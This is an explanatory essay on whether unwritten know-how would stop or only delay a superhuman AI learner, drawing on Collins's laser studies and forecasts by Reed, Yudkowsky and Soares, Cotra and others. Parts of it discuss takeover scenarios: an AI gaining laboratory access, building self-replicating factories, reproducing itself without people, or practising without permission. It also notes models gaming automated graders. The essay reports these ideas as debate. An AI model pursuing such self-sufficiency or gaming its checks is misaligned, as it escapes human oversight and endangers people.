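# Does tacit knowledge stop a superhuman AI learner or only delay it?

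## What tacit knowledge is and why it might limit AI

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people use but have not put into words, whether or not they could. One of the best-documented cases is the spread of a new kind of laser, around 1970, from the Canadian laboratory that invented it to the British groups that wanted one. The sociologist Harry Collins traced that spread in *The TEA Set* (1974) and found nobody who had built the laser from written sources alone.

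The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric pressure) laser is a carbon dioxide laser that runs at ordinary air pressure. It needs an electrical discharge spread evenly through the gas, but at that pressure the discharge tends to form an arc, a single bright channel of current. The Canadian design avoided this by sending an electrical pulse too short for an arc to form across the laser's axis instead of along it. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler of the two early versions could build another in a few days.

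Newcomers had a much harder time. Collins interviewed scientists at seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser, and later at five in North America. Several groups had tried and failed to build it from papers, preprints and internal reports. The laboratories that got a laser running had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working one, often repeatedly, or had a member who had spent time there. The person helping also had to have built one. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both failed.

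Half a century later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explained why the failed copies did not lase, though they looked like lasers. A builder working from the circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor, which stores the charge for the pulse, on the bench, and the lead from it up to the top electrode was then too long. A longer lead has more inductance, so it resists the sudden change of current that this laser needs. Visitors to a working laboratory had seen a metal frame that held the capacitor close to the electrode, and they could copy the frame without knowing what it was for.

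Sometimes the experts passed on requirements that turned out to be unnecessary. One laboratory gave out equations for the curve of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very exactly. A group that tried to meet this standard failed and lost perhaps six months and £2,000. Another British group filed the shapes roughly from templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. So the people who had the skill did not know which parts of it mattered. One builder told Collins that he had four conflicting theories of how the device worked.

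Tacit knowledge does not account for every failure in the study. Some laboratories were competing, and their scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Others admitted that the early papers were meant to claim priority. A reader lacks the same information whether someone withheld a dimension or nobody had noticed it. Collins also chose a new experimental field because tacit skill is unusually visible there, and he did not claim that contact was strictly necessary. A laboratory might reinvent the laser, and he noted that one British and one French group had been at most six months behind the Canadians with the more advanced version. The possibility of rediscovering the missing know-how by trial matters most for a machine.

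### Knowing how and knowing more than one can tell

Philosophers had described the underlying distinction well before Collins went into the laboratories. Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, separated knowing that something is the case from knowing how to do something. His example is a chess player who tells a poor opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim fits the position or how to apply it. Learning a further truth about how to apply maxims would not solve the problem, because he would have to apply that truth too, which would take another, and so on without end. At some point a person has to be able to do the thing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, Ryle's position has been the received view among philosophers, against the "intellectualist"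 view that knowing how is a form of knowing that.

Ryle held that one can always explain why a skilled person tends to succeed, "in principle, if not in practice". His point was that a reader could have the complete explanation and still lack the skill.

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who turned to philosophy, gave the subject its name and its best-known sentence, "we can know more than we can tell", which comes from Polanyi, in *The Tacit Dimension*. His bicycle example is more exact than the slogan. Polanyi (1966), in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, writes out the rule that keeps a cyclist upright. A rider who has tipped by an angle α must steer a curve towards that side with a radius r that grows with the square of the speed v and shrinks with the angle:

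r ∝ v²/α

According to ordinary mechanics, a cyclist moving at 5 metres a second and leaning by 3 degrees balances on a curve with a radius of about 49 metres. Nobody learns to ride by working this out. Riders follow something close to the formula without ever having seen it, and even people who know it by heart fall off until they have practised. But the controller of a motorised bicycle with a tilt sensor could evaluate such a rule many times a second, so a machine may be able to use knowledge that one person cannot usefully tell another.

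### What nobody has written down and what nobody could

The papers left out the length of the laser's lead, and most advice on cycling leaves out what a cyclist does with the handlebars. These omissions differ because one sentence would have been enough to tell others about the lead once somebody had noticed that it mattered, but no sentence can teach someone to balance.

Much of the tacit knowledge in laboratories could in principle be written down, but nobody has bothered to do it. In *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, the physicist Iulia Georgescu and the technology-policy scholar Venkatesh Narayanamurti give as examples the reason behind a design choice and the assumptions made in cleaning raw data. They add that many scholars believe some tacit knowledge can't be made explicit, but that the matter is not settled.

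Collins argued for such a remainder with an example from school algebra. A pupil has to know that *x* means the same in chalk as in print, that it can stand for anything, that a capital X is sometimes a different quantity, and that *x* in one equation need not equal *x* in the next. The rules keep growing in number until they resemble a list of every use of *x* so far, and a pupil cannot work out how to use *x* in a new case from such a list.

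The line between the two cases moves as people investigate. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, allowed that motion studies, which break a skilled movement into parts, can identify some of the muscular acts that the performer could never have named. He thought such studies always incomplete, because a learner who has mastered the parts must still discover the knack of coordinating them. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026), in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, which also presents their own commercial memory design, propose a sharper test that separates tacit knowledge people can state when asked a new question from tacit knowledge that is lost when stated, as when Polanyi's pianist falters on attending to his fingers. Collins later divided tacit knowledge into relational, somatic and collective kinds, the last of which, in Taber's summary, belongs to a society rather than a person.

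Even if nobody can write a skill down, it doesn't follow that no machine can learn it. Polanyi's own account shows why, at least for individual skills. He says that a pupil discovers, by his own effort, something that the teacher could not tell him. Such a skill can't be learned from text, but people learn skills like this all the time by practice.

### Why this could limit an AI

Today's language models get most of their knowledge from text. Georgescu and Narayanamurti compare scientific knowledge to an iceberg. The tip is the published record, about 170 million items in the Dimensions index, and they estimate that AI developers can openly access or license slightly less than half of it. Technical reports, manuals and lab notebooks are below the waterline. Deeper still is knowledge that survives only in people's memories, including knowledge of most failed experiments. A model trained on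 the published record has been exposed to far more text than any physicist has read, but it has no experience of working out why a laser won't lase.

Their essay treats mathematics as the exception, because mathematicians write down more of what they do than almost any other scientists, and AI has done well there. Chuma and colleagues report that in July 2026 a model called Fable helped to find a counterexample to the three-dimensional Jacobian conjecture, an open problem about polynomial functions, and that a brief calculation verified it. This case fits the idea that AI advances fastest where the written record is fullest, but it fits equally well with AI advancing fastest where answers are easy to check. Laboratories and factories usually have neither a full record nor an easy way to check answers. Georgescu and Narayanamurti conclude that robots will have to learn by practising in the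 lab, as doctoral students do.

How long the practice would take depends on the learner. A superhuman learner here means a hypothetical AI that acquires skills with fewer attempts, or in less time, than the best people. An AI that learns in less time might still make as many attempts as a person, or more, but in fewer days. No such system exists for physical work today, so every claim about what one would do is a projection.

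The definition deliberately refers to learning, not intelligence. David Hugh-Jones argued in *Training AI will take longer than you think* (Wyclif's Dust, 2025) that even a very clever person who changes jobs takes a long time to learn the new one, and that an AI cleverer than any human might have to do the same, one trade after another. He offers this as a reason for doubt and has no measurements of robots to support it. But he is right that assuming an AI has a superhuman intellect does not show that it would be a superhuman learner.

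### The working vocabulary

A trial is one attempt whose result can teach the learner something, such as wiring up a laser and firing it. Cycle time is the time from starting a physical trial to having its result. Firing the laser takes an instant, but a trial that changes the electrodes includes making them. Collins estimated that building the more advanced TEA laser would take perhaps several weeks because of the machining. As an illustration, if each rebuild took three weeks and its design depended on the result of the last, ten rebuilds would take thirty weeks, however fast the designer could think.

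A simulation is a computer model of a physical process, in which a trial takes only computing time. It contains only what its makers put into it. A simulation of the TEA laser based on its circuit diagram, which treated the leads as perfect conductors, would have left out the property of the leads that stopped the real copies from working.

A neural network is a program made of many simple arithmetic units joined by connections. Each connection's strength is a number called a weight, and training changes the weights little by little to improve the network's output. Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word of existing text. In reinforcement learning, the network attempts a task and the training procedure rewards success. This is closer to practicing a skill, but it requires tasks where success can be distinguished from failure.

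A trained network's weights hold what it has learned, but usually nobody can read the skill off them as a set of rules. Chuma and colleagues point out that no one can state the preferences among moves learned by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, and its successors. In that sense a network also has tacit knowledge. But an engineer can copy the network's weights exactly onto another computer, which no one can do with a physicist's tacit knowledge.

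### What the delay is a delay of

How long tacit knowledge would hold an AI back depends on which end point we choose. The TEA laser, for example, reached three end points at very different times.

| End point | What it requires | The TEA laser |
|---|---|---|
| First success | The thing works once | The Canadian laboratory operated one early in 1968 |
| Reliable repetition | It works whenever it is needed | One scientist said that big lasers worked perhaps one day in five |
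| Production at scale | Many working copies, made routinely | By 1974 two or three firms were selling versions |

People tend to skip the middle row. The same scientist said that laboratories did not normally demonstrate their big lasers "because they don't work", even after the device had appeared in journals. One British group built what it thought was an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run or say why, and gave up. When the lasers were sold commercially, the know-how was still not fully written down. The Canadian inventors gave their licensees continuing advice along with engineers' drawings.

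Much of the argument about AI and physical skill confuses these end points. One person cites a robot that has performed a delicate task, which is evidence of a first success. Another replies that factories take years to raise their output, which is evidence about production. Both can be right because they are talking about different end points. Which one matters depends on the case. A single working device may be enough for some dangerous purposes, while replacing an industry requires production at scale.

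We also need to be careful about when we start counting the delay. The Canadian military kept the TEA laser classified for two years, and that part of the delay was due to secrecy. Collins (2001) describes Russian measurements of the quality factor of sapphire, roughly how slowly a vibration in the crystal dies away, which Western laboratories repeated only some twenty years later. He attributes "at least some" of that delay to the failure to pass on tacit knowledge. Nobody knows how much, and we can't tell from the twenty years how long a group working on nothing else would have needed.

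Records of human delay are nevertheless the main evidence, and people draw opposite conclusions from them. On the durable-barrier view, tacit knowledge will hold AI back for as long as it has held people back, limiting its physical power for many years. On the short-delay view, a superhuman learner would go through the same trials faster and get past the barrier in weeks or months.

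## Who expects a lasting barrier and who expects a short delay

Few people on either side mention tacit knowledge by name. The two sides argue about the wider question of whether an AI could work out how to do things in the physical world mostly by thinking, or would have to try them. Tacit knowledge is part of what it would have to learn by trying.

### The case for a lasting barrier

The most detailed recent argument comes from Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*. Tom Reed is answering a common forecast in which AI systems take over AI research and soon afterwards become better than people at everything else, without leaving the data centre. He argues as follows:

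1. Most skills can be acquired only by practising them.
2. For most tasks, AI companies have no data that a model could practise on.
3. Better sample efficiency, which means needing less experience to reach a given level of skill, can't fix this, because in most cases the relevant data doesn't exist at all.
4. Simulations and computer-generated data can't fix it either.
5. Therefore the data for most skills will come only from using AI throughout the economy, and superintelligence across all fields has to wait for that.

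To support the first premise, Reed points to how uneven today's models are. He writes that few people in 2016 would have predicted a system that outscores Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but is nowhere near able to practise law and still loses at tic-tac-toe. He also looks at how companies add abilities. Mechanize, a firm that builds training tasks, says one engineer spends a week on each task to fix a single failure that someone has noticed in a leading model. If ability were one general quantity that a model had more or less of, companies would not need to fix failures one at a time.

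The second premise depends on the difference between writing about a task and a record of somebody doing it. The internet contains programmers' actual work, in the form of code, but for most other jobs it has descriptions, commentary and advice. Reed compares training on this material to training AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, on chess commentary. Ryle's chess player learned from similar material, memorising every maxim, and still played badly.

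Reed gives two reasons for the third premise. He argues that past gains in efficiency came mostly from better data and only slightly from better algorithms. He also argues that needing a thousandth of the data doesn't help a learner that has none. The second reason is stronger, but it applies only where there is no relevant data, and his opponents deny that this is usually the case.

Reed thinks simulation fails partly because an AI shut in a data centre couldn't tell whether it was improving. By his account, software maintainers would reject almost half the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a test of programming ability. An AI that trained against such a grader would get better at satisfying the grader. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, which gives the essay its title. Reed adds, more tentatively, that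 some data exists only once customers, voters or rivals respond to what the AI does. That applies more to his examples of running a large company or becoming president than to a laser, because a laser's response to a longer lead doesn't depend on anybody's preferences.

Reed considers whether an AI might leave the data centre with few practical skills but a superhuman ability to acquire them. He replies that nobody could develop such a learner without a varied set of real problems, because there would be no way to tell a good learning method from a bad one. He also allows that an AI company could build its own factories and pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors, though this would cost a lot and take time.

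Reed gives no number of years. He expects the world to look nothing like normal in 50 years, and he warns that he would like his conclusion to be true. His argument is about where the learning has to happen. It implies a delay of decades only if an AI would also learn slowly once it is out in the world.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), supply a premise of that kind. Narayanan condensed their position in slides for a World Bank conference, and for practical skill it comes to this:

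1. A new AI method has to become a product, people have to adopt the product, and organisations have to change how they work. Each stage has its own speed limit.
2. Learning from the internet is over, and AI now needs to learn by doing.
3. AI learns by doing where people have adopted it, and adoption happens at human speed.
4. Therefore practical ability will improve over decades, as it did with self-driving cars.

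As evidence on adoption, he cites estimates that perhaps 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. He compares this to the electrification of factories, which required firms to reorganise. The third premise assumes that people decide where AI gets to practise, so it would be weaker if an AI had its own workshop or practised without permission.

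Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that there is much room to improve on human performance. In a passage that the economics blog Noahpinion quotes, they say that in many fields the remaining error comes from chance in the events themselves, and that trained people are already close to the limit. For example, they predict that AI will not forecast elections meaningfully better than trained people do. If the same were true of craft skills, a machine could not become much better than trained people at glassblowing or welding, but it might still reach their level quickly.

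Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, made a simpler argument in a 2008 essay. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that enough intelligence can solve a problem by itself. He argued that no mind could find out how the body ages just by reading all the existing research and thinking about it. Somebody has to do experiments, and those go at the pace of the living things being studied. He concluded that a smarter-than-human AI would not suddenly bring cures or rebuild the world's infrastructure. Kelly's argument depends only on some indispensable experiments taking years, not on Reed's premise that the data is absent everywhere.

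The economist Robin Hanson argued against a different claim that same year in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), a book that collects an exchange of blog posts. Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that one AI project might improve itself so fast that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson held that a capable mind gets most of its ability from a large stock of acquired content, and much less from a few insights into how to design minds. He argued that because a whole economy produces and trades this content bit by bit, one project would have to buy or borrow most of what it needed and couldn't get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson did think that machine intelligence could make the world economy grow much faster. His argument counts against a single AI acquiring the world's skills alone, but it has little bearing on how fast a world full of AIs would acquire them.

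### The case for a short delay

Yudkowsky returned to the question with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their subject is a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses every human at almost every mental task, and they believe that one built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. In their story of how this could happen, an AI gets access to biological laboratories and eventually invents microscopic factories that copy themselves. Physical know-how could obviously hold up such a plan. Their answer, from the book and its online supplement, runs roughly like this:

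1. A superintelligence would think at least 10,000 times faster than people, so it would spend most of its time waiting for the physical world.
2. It could often do without a test, because earlier observations already contain the answer.
3. Where it did need a test, it could find a faster one, run many at once, or combine several in one.
4. It would use its first experiments to build faster laboratories and tools.
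5. Where it was still unsure, it could build devices that would work whichever answer turned out to be right.
6. Therefore the need for experiments would slow a superintelligence down, but probably not by enough to hinder it much.

The figure of 10,000 comes from the book's first chapter, according to the supplement's page *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*. At that speed, the learner could do about 27 years of human thinking in one day, and about 575 years during a three-week wait for new laser electrodes. The wait would still take three weeks, but the learner could use that thinking time to choose what to try next.

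Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that such a mind would get physical results 10,000 times faster. On the supplement's page *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip with two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse reduces the travel to 12 minutes. In general, if thinking takes time *T* and waiting takes time *W*, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, then:

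total time = *T*/*s* + *W*

The shopper's trip now takes 1.2 hours, so it is 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would make it only three times as fast, because the hour in the shop remains. That hour corresponds to the slow experiment in Kelly's argument. Yudkowsky and Soares think intelligence can also reduce *W*, and their premises 2 to 5 describe ways to do so. In one of their examples, the AI orders a single bacterium with the genetic code for every drug it wants to test, so it makes one laboratory request instead of many.

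In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) reviews the book and quotes its passage on how fast a superintelligence could advance biochemistry. According to the book, the superintelligence would run advanced simulations, "squeeze every drop of information" from existing observations, and over-engineer its technology to allow for whatever it still didn't know. Kraus grants that these methods could bring very large speed-ups, but doubts that they would make something like self-replicating microscopic factories easy, particularly for an AI only moderately smarter than people.

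Yudkowsky and Soares contradict Reed most directly on premise 2. They argue that careful thinkers didn't need to wait for astronomers to test Einstein's general theory of relativity on starlight during an eclipse, because the theory already accounted for an oddity in Mercury's orbit. The TEA laser also gives them some support. The physics of inductance was in the textbooks, and a builder who had calculated what a longer lead does to a very short pulse might have found the fault without visiting anyone. It's harder to see what anyone could have calculated about the big lasers that worked one day in five for reasons nobody could explain.

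Their example for premise 4 is the Human Genome Project. Its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. Researchers did most of the mapping in the final two years, using improved methods and equipment. This example can support either side, because researchers noticed what was slowing them down and removed much of it, but about eleven years passed before most of the map existed.

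Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has worked on AI forecasting since 2018, often appears in this debate as a representative of the fast view. Reed quotes her as saying that AI would need "only months or weeks or days" to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. He offers this as the extreme version of the view, and it would be a mistake to read it as her central forecast. In a February 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, she put Yudkowsky and Soares's book at the far end of the range of opinion and gave a slower expectation of her own:

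1. Probably in the early 2030s, AI will do any task that a person can do remotely from a computer better than the best human experts.
2. Such AIs could use human physical labour to build robotic bodies and tools for themselves.
3. Robotics is advancing quickly, for the same reasons as other AI: large models, lots of data, and imitation.
4. Therefore, perhaps within a year or a couple of years of the first step, AIs could control enough machinery to make more of themselves, including the chip factories, the repairs and the supply of raw materials.

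She said her uncertainty about how hard the physical part would be is "pretty wide". Her estimate of a year or two is for production at scale, the most demanding of the three end points, so on her view a first success at a particular task could come much sooner.

The second step depends most on tacit knowledge, since the people doing the work might need skills that the AI couldn't give them. Cotra raised this herself in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, where she thought it more likely than not that within ten years AI would be able to sustain itself without people. She suggested also forecasting an earlier milestone, at which AI still needs people. That would mean asking how many people it needs, and whether they need specialised expertise or could just follow the AI's directions.

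### Positions in between

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is harder to classify. Reed counts him among those who expect AI research to unlock everything else, and cites his forecast of 50 to 100 years of biological progress in a decade. But in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), the essay where he made that forecast, Amodei rejected the idea that a very capable AI would transform the world in seconds or days. He listed five limits on the value of extra intelligence: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics.

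Amodei expected the first four to loosen with time, because intelligence can find ways around them. For instance, researchers might learn from cells in a dish what used to require live animals. His forecast amounts to progress at five to ten times the usual rate. If that rate applied to the twenty years that Western laboratories took to repeat the Russian sapphire measurements, the delay would shrink to between two and four years. That falls between the delays implied by the short-delay view and by most versions of the lasting-barrier view.

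Amodei later argued, in an interview with podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that practice on many tasks would carry over to new ones, much as early language models had picked up general abilities from broad text. Reed, who describes the exchange, rejects this premise. He thinks the analogy is weak and says he has seen no compelling evidence for it.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind leave more of the question open in *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which describes how AI might progress from human-level ability to a system more capable than large organisations of people. They estimate that effective computing power, which combines more and better chips with more efficient programs, grows about tenfold a year. They expect frictions to make any such growth level off eventually, but say nobody knows when this would start to happen to automated AI research. They treat whether the frictions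 will be negligible or substantial as a question for research.

Two of their points bear on the argument about practical skill. They think that a shortage of good training data "may be overcome relatively smoothly" if AI systems practise in simulation and in the real world, which is roughly what Reed says an isolated data centre cannot do. But they also say that even a superintelligence would not be all-powerful, and that the kind and amount of equipment AI has for acting on the world will matter greatly. They make no forecast for robotics, so we can't use their growth figures to estimate how long an AI would take to learn a trade.

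Noahpinion suggests that machines may never be as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs, but still expects AI to pick up the small unwritten tricks that make some producers so hard to copy. Chinese refiners, for example, have spent four decades learning how to separate rare earths cheaply. A lagging American refiner could fit its plant with sensors, have its workers wear smart glasses and gloves, and let an AI suggest many small changes, keep the ones that worked and start again. Noahpinion asks readers to imagine companies improving their processes five times faster than today. That number is only an illustration, and the experiments would still have to take place in a real plant.

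### Which premises divide them

Almost everyone in this debate expects some delay. Yudkowsky and Soares concede in their online supplement that even a civilisation of brilliant, very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. Reed does not think superintelligence is impossible. The two sides disagree about how long the delay would last, and discussion has not brought them much closer. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that each side has an explanation for the other's mistake. People who expect slow change have heard many predictions of revolution that came to nothing, while people who expect fast change have looked into many claimed bottlenecks and found that they would slow the most extreme growth but still leave it far above today's rate.

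Those who expect a lasting barrier have to show that, for at least one skill the AI needs, every way around the missing know-how fails or is slow. Those who expect a short delay have to show that every skill the AI needs has at least one fast workaround, which can differ from skill to skill. The premises in the table therefore have to be judged separately for each skill.

| Premise in dispute | Side that needs it to be true | What the other side holds |
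|---|---|---|
| The data for most practical skills does not exist until someone practises them | Lasting barrier | Existing observations often contain the answer already |
| Simulation cannot supply the missing practice | Lasting barrier | Some AIs have already learned to control robots in simulation |
| Practice at one task helps little with the next | Lasting barrier | Practice on enough different tasks produces general ability |
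| AI can learn by doing only as fast as people and firms adopt it | Lasting barrier | An AI could run its own trials, or have people run them |
| Better thinking can replace most physical trials | Short delay, unless the trials themselves are quick | Thinking cannot supply facts that nobody has observed |
| The remaining trials can run side by side or be made faster | Short delay, unless very few remain | Some trials must follow one another, and living things and machines set their own pace |
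| People without a skill could do the work under an AI's direction | Short delay, unless robots or willing experts can do it | Directions alone do not give a person the skill |

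## Three kinds of tacit knowledge and which of them a machine can acquire

How fast a learner could make up for missing know-how depends partly on why nobody has written it down. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Harry Collins used that reason to divide tacit knowledge into three kinds: relational, somatic and collective. He concluded that machines could in principle have the first two, but that nobody knew how to give them collective tacit knowledge.

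### Why the knowledge stays unwritten

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that somebody could write down but nobody has, because of secrecy, habit or oversight. Much of the knowledge behind the Russian sapphire measurements, which Western laboratories were slow to repeat, was of this kind. The experimenters hung the crystal from a thread in a vacuum and timed how long its vibrations took to die away. A thread that rubs on the crystal takes energy from it, so the result depended on details such as which thread to use and how to grease it. The physicists in Moscow had found choices that worked, and they could have explained most of them in a few sentences to anyone who knew what to ask. A group in Glasgow got the result after a physicist from Moscow worked alongside them.

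But judging how much grease is enough depends partly on feel, which is somatic tacit knowledge, the skill held in a body's trained movements and perceptions. Collins's standard example, like Polanyi's, is balancing on a bicycle. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, reports Collins's argument that people cannot compute fast enough to use the physics while they ride.

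The same cyclist needs collective tacit knowledge to ride in traffic. She has to judge whether a driver who slows down is giving way, and how pushy she can be before other road users object. The answers differ between cities and change over the years, and no highway code contains them all. People learn them by riding among others who already know them. Collins therefore treats this knowledge as belonging to a community, which individuals can use only while they take part in its life.

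These reasons determine what Collins expects of machines. A newcomer lacks relational knowledge because other people haven't stated it, so a machine can acquire it by being told or by working it out. Balancing is tacit for people because they calculate slowly, and a machine doesn't have that weakness. But a community keeps changing its conventions, so an engineer who programmed today's traffic manners into a machine would soon have to update them. Chuma and colleagues draw the same line. They claim that their memory design has counterparts of relational and somatic knowledge, but they don't claim one for collective knowledge.

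Cheng disagrees with Collins about the somatic kind. Cheng argues that a butcher's skill stays unwritten because no list of if-then rules can capture variables that keep changing one another. The best wrist angle, for example, depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade has gone, which depends on the force of the last stroke. But physicists routinely describe such systems with differential equations, which computers can solve approximately. The objection also doesn't challenge Collins's conclusion that machines can acquire this kind of skill, because Cheng thinks robots can learn it through extensive trial and error.

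A machine would still need a body that can feel what a person feels. In *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 scientists who work in laboratories or in the field, including physicists who make fuel capsules for nuclear fusion. These physicists handle the capsules partly by feel, and Hou and colleagues point out that even video doesn't record whether a capsule feels wrong in the tool. The scientists said AI could not match this kind of skill, but they were mostly thinking of chatbots. The study also collected opinions without testing any system, so it is better evidence about missing data and sensors than about what a robot could learn.

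### Actions that depend on who is watching

Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch had earlier drawn a related distinction between kinds of action. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, explain it with a salute and a greeting. A salute is mimeomorphic, meaning that anyone who repeats the movement has repeated the action. A greeting is polimorphic, because the right movements change with the social setting. Somebody who greeted a close friend, a judge and a stranger at a funeral with the same wave would seem joking, hostile or mad to at least one of them. A machine can perform mimeomorphic actions by copying movements, without understanding anybody, but to perform polimorphic actions well it has to know how people will interpret them.

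Much workshop skill appears to be mimeomorphic. A welder moves differently for every joint, but the differences depend on the metal, not on who is watching. Collins and Thorne see no reason why machines should not contribute to research in what they call hypernormal sciences, such as molecular biology, where everyone with a doctorate agrees on the procedures and the remaining work consists of solving set puzzles. Collins's argument therefore supports the durable-barrier view less for laboratory and factory skills than for deciding which experiment is worth doing and whose results to believe.

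### The physicists and the goats

Collins studied one such judgement by sending a small group of gravitational-wave physicists an article in which a physics professor argued that the field's standard detectors, which send light through evacuated tubes, could not work. One physicist thought the article professionally written, but they all recognised it as fringe science and chose not to study it further. They had never heard of the journal or the author, they noticed that both mostly cited their own circle, and they thought the time for attacks on relativity had passed.

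Collins and Thorne count this as collective tacit knowledge. They say that physicists acquire it mainly by talking in small, closed groups, whereas a language model has access only to what people write. They accept that a model might arrive at similar criteria from the written record. But they object that a model which judged ideas by how often people had stated them would reject every new one, whereas the physicists knew that they might be missing "an unknown Einstein". Several of the physicists' reasons, however, rested on facts that a reader could look up, such as the author's thin record and the pattern of citations. Collins and Thorne didn't ask any model to judge the same article, so the case shows how the physicists decided but not whether a model would have decided differently.

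Collins and Thorne did test models on a puzzle, the Monty Hall problem. A game-show contestant picks one of three doors, knowing that one hides a car and the others hide goats. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and offers the contestant a switch. Switching wins the car two times in three. In 2023 the writer Colin Fraser told ChatGPT that the doors were made of glass, and it still recommended switching, even though the contestant could see the car. A year or so later, models got this version right. Collins and Thorne think that people had discussed it online in the meantime, or that developers had corrected the answer by hand.

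So they wrote a new version in which the players are the few survivors of an apocalypse. A player who wants a goat should keep the first box, which has a goat in it two times out of three. In April 2025 they gave this version to 20 models, and all 20 recommended switching. They also asked people. Of the 14 who replied, they kept the ten who gave usable explanations, and all ten considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

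The comparison behind this striking contrast was uneven. Collins and Thorne first explained the original problem and its solution to the people, which may have made the apocalypse stand out as the new element. They also discarded two answers for lacking an explanation. They expect models to handle the puzzle within a year or two of its publication, and say that this would show only that people had written about it. Their account is therefore compatible with both a failure now and a success later, and only a puzzle that nobody has discussed can test it. Collins had informally tried one in which the doors stayed opaque but the goats defecated on their way into the boxes, and ChatGPT answered correctly. Collins and Thorne admit that how it did this "remains a puzzle".

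### Could a model join the group?

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) argues that language models can already have tacit knowledge. It uses the philosopher Martin Davies's definition: a system has tacit knowledge of a rule when the rule is not stored anywhere as a statement, but a common mechanism inside the system makes it behave accordingly. A network that answers a hundred questions about the Eiffel Tower would meet this definition if one mechanism produced all the answers, but not if it had memorised each answer separately.

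Davies thought neural networks could not meet his conditions, because the same word produces a different pattern of activity in each context. Budding replies that modern models place words with similar meanings close together, which is enough to send them through the same processing. Her main evidence is an experiment by Meng and colleagues, who changed a small part of a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in another city. The model's answers to differently worded questions were then also consistent with the new location. Budding calls this evidence preliminary.

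Budding's argument doesn't refute Collins, because they use "tacit" differently. Budding uses it to describe how a model stores what it has learned, while Collins uses it to describe where a learner has to go to learn something. The location of the Eiffel Tower, for example, is explicit knowledge among people, however a model stores it. But if Budding is right, a model can hold general rules that nobody stated to it, which is one thing it would need to pick up a community's unwritten habits.

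A more direct objection to Collins is that an AI could sit in on a group's meetings, read its messages and watch its experiments, and so have access to what never reaches print. Collins and Thorne raise this possibility and say "the potential is there". They imagine a model that spends years among gravitational-wave physicists, as Collins did for 45 years. But they argue that it would still lack what Collins lacked, a general apprenticeship in physics before specialising, and that people learn from talk only through structured exposure of this kind. They add that a model that learned from every conversation it heard would be dangerous, because it would have no trusted circle to filter what it took in.

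A developer could, however, arrange an apprenticeship by choosing which groups a model joined and in what order. Once Collins and Thorne allow this, they are describing a training programme that would be slow and awkward to run, rather than something a machine cannot do in principle. The model would also have to contribute to discussions, as a junior physicist does, by making suggestions, hearing colleagues criticise them and gradually learning which criticisms matter. Colleagues would have to be willing to spend time on the model's suggestions, and Collins and Thorne note that nobody currently invites models into these discussions.

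### What text carries into the laboratory

The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) asks practical questions about laboratory methods and why an experiment has gone wrong, and leading models have outperformed experts on tests of this sort. Either someone has written down the tacit knowledge these questions require, or the models can work it out from general biology. But a high score is limited evidence of practical ability. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes one developer's results, the test measures practical knowledge and not the ability to carry a project through, and 172 of its 279 questions need images, which the developer left out. The questions also come from experts who have already noticed the problem and described it in the right terms.

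Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied beginners who had to notice the problem themselves. They put 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The participants had goals but no instructions, and had to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Half of them, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI, and the rest could use both the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. The main outcome was whether a participant succeeded at all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

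Four of the 77 people with AI managed it (5.2 per cent), against five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference well within chance. Because so few people succeeded, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a benefit even if AI had doubled the odds of success. In an analysis of all the tasks together, done after the fact, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps before they stopped.

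Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches sterile technique, or what healthy cells look like, better than written advice does. That fits somatic knowledge, but tacit skill doesn't explain everything that went wrong. In the DNA task the models often gave incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials, though people can state the correct ones exactly.

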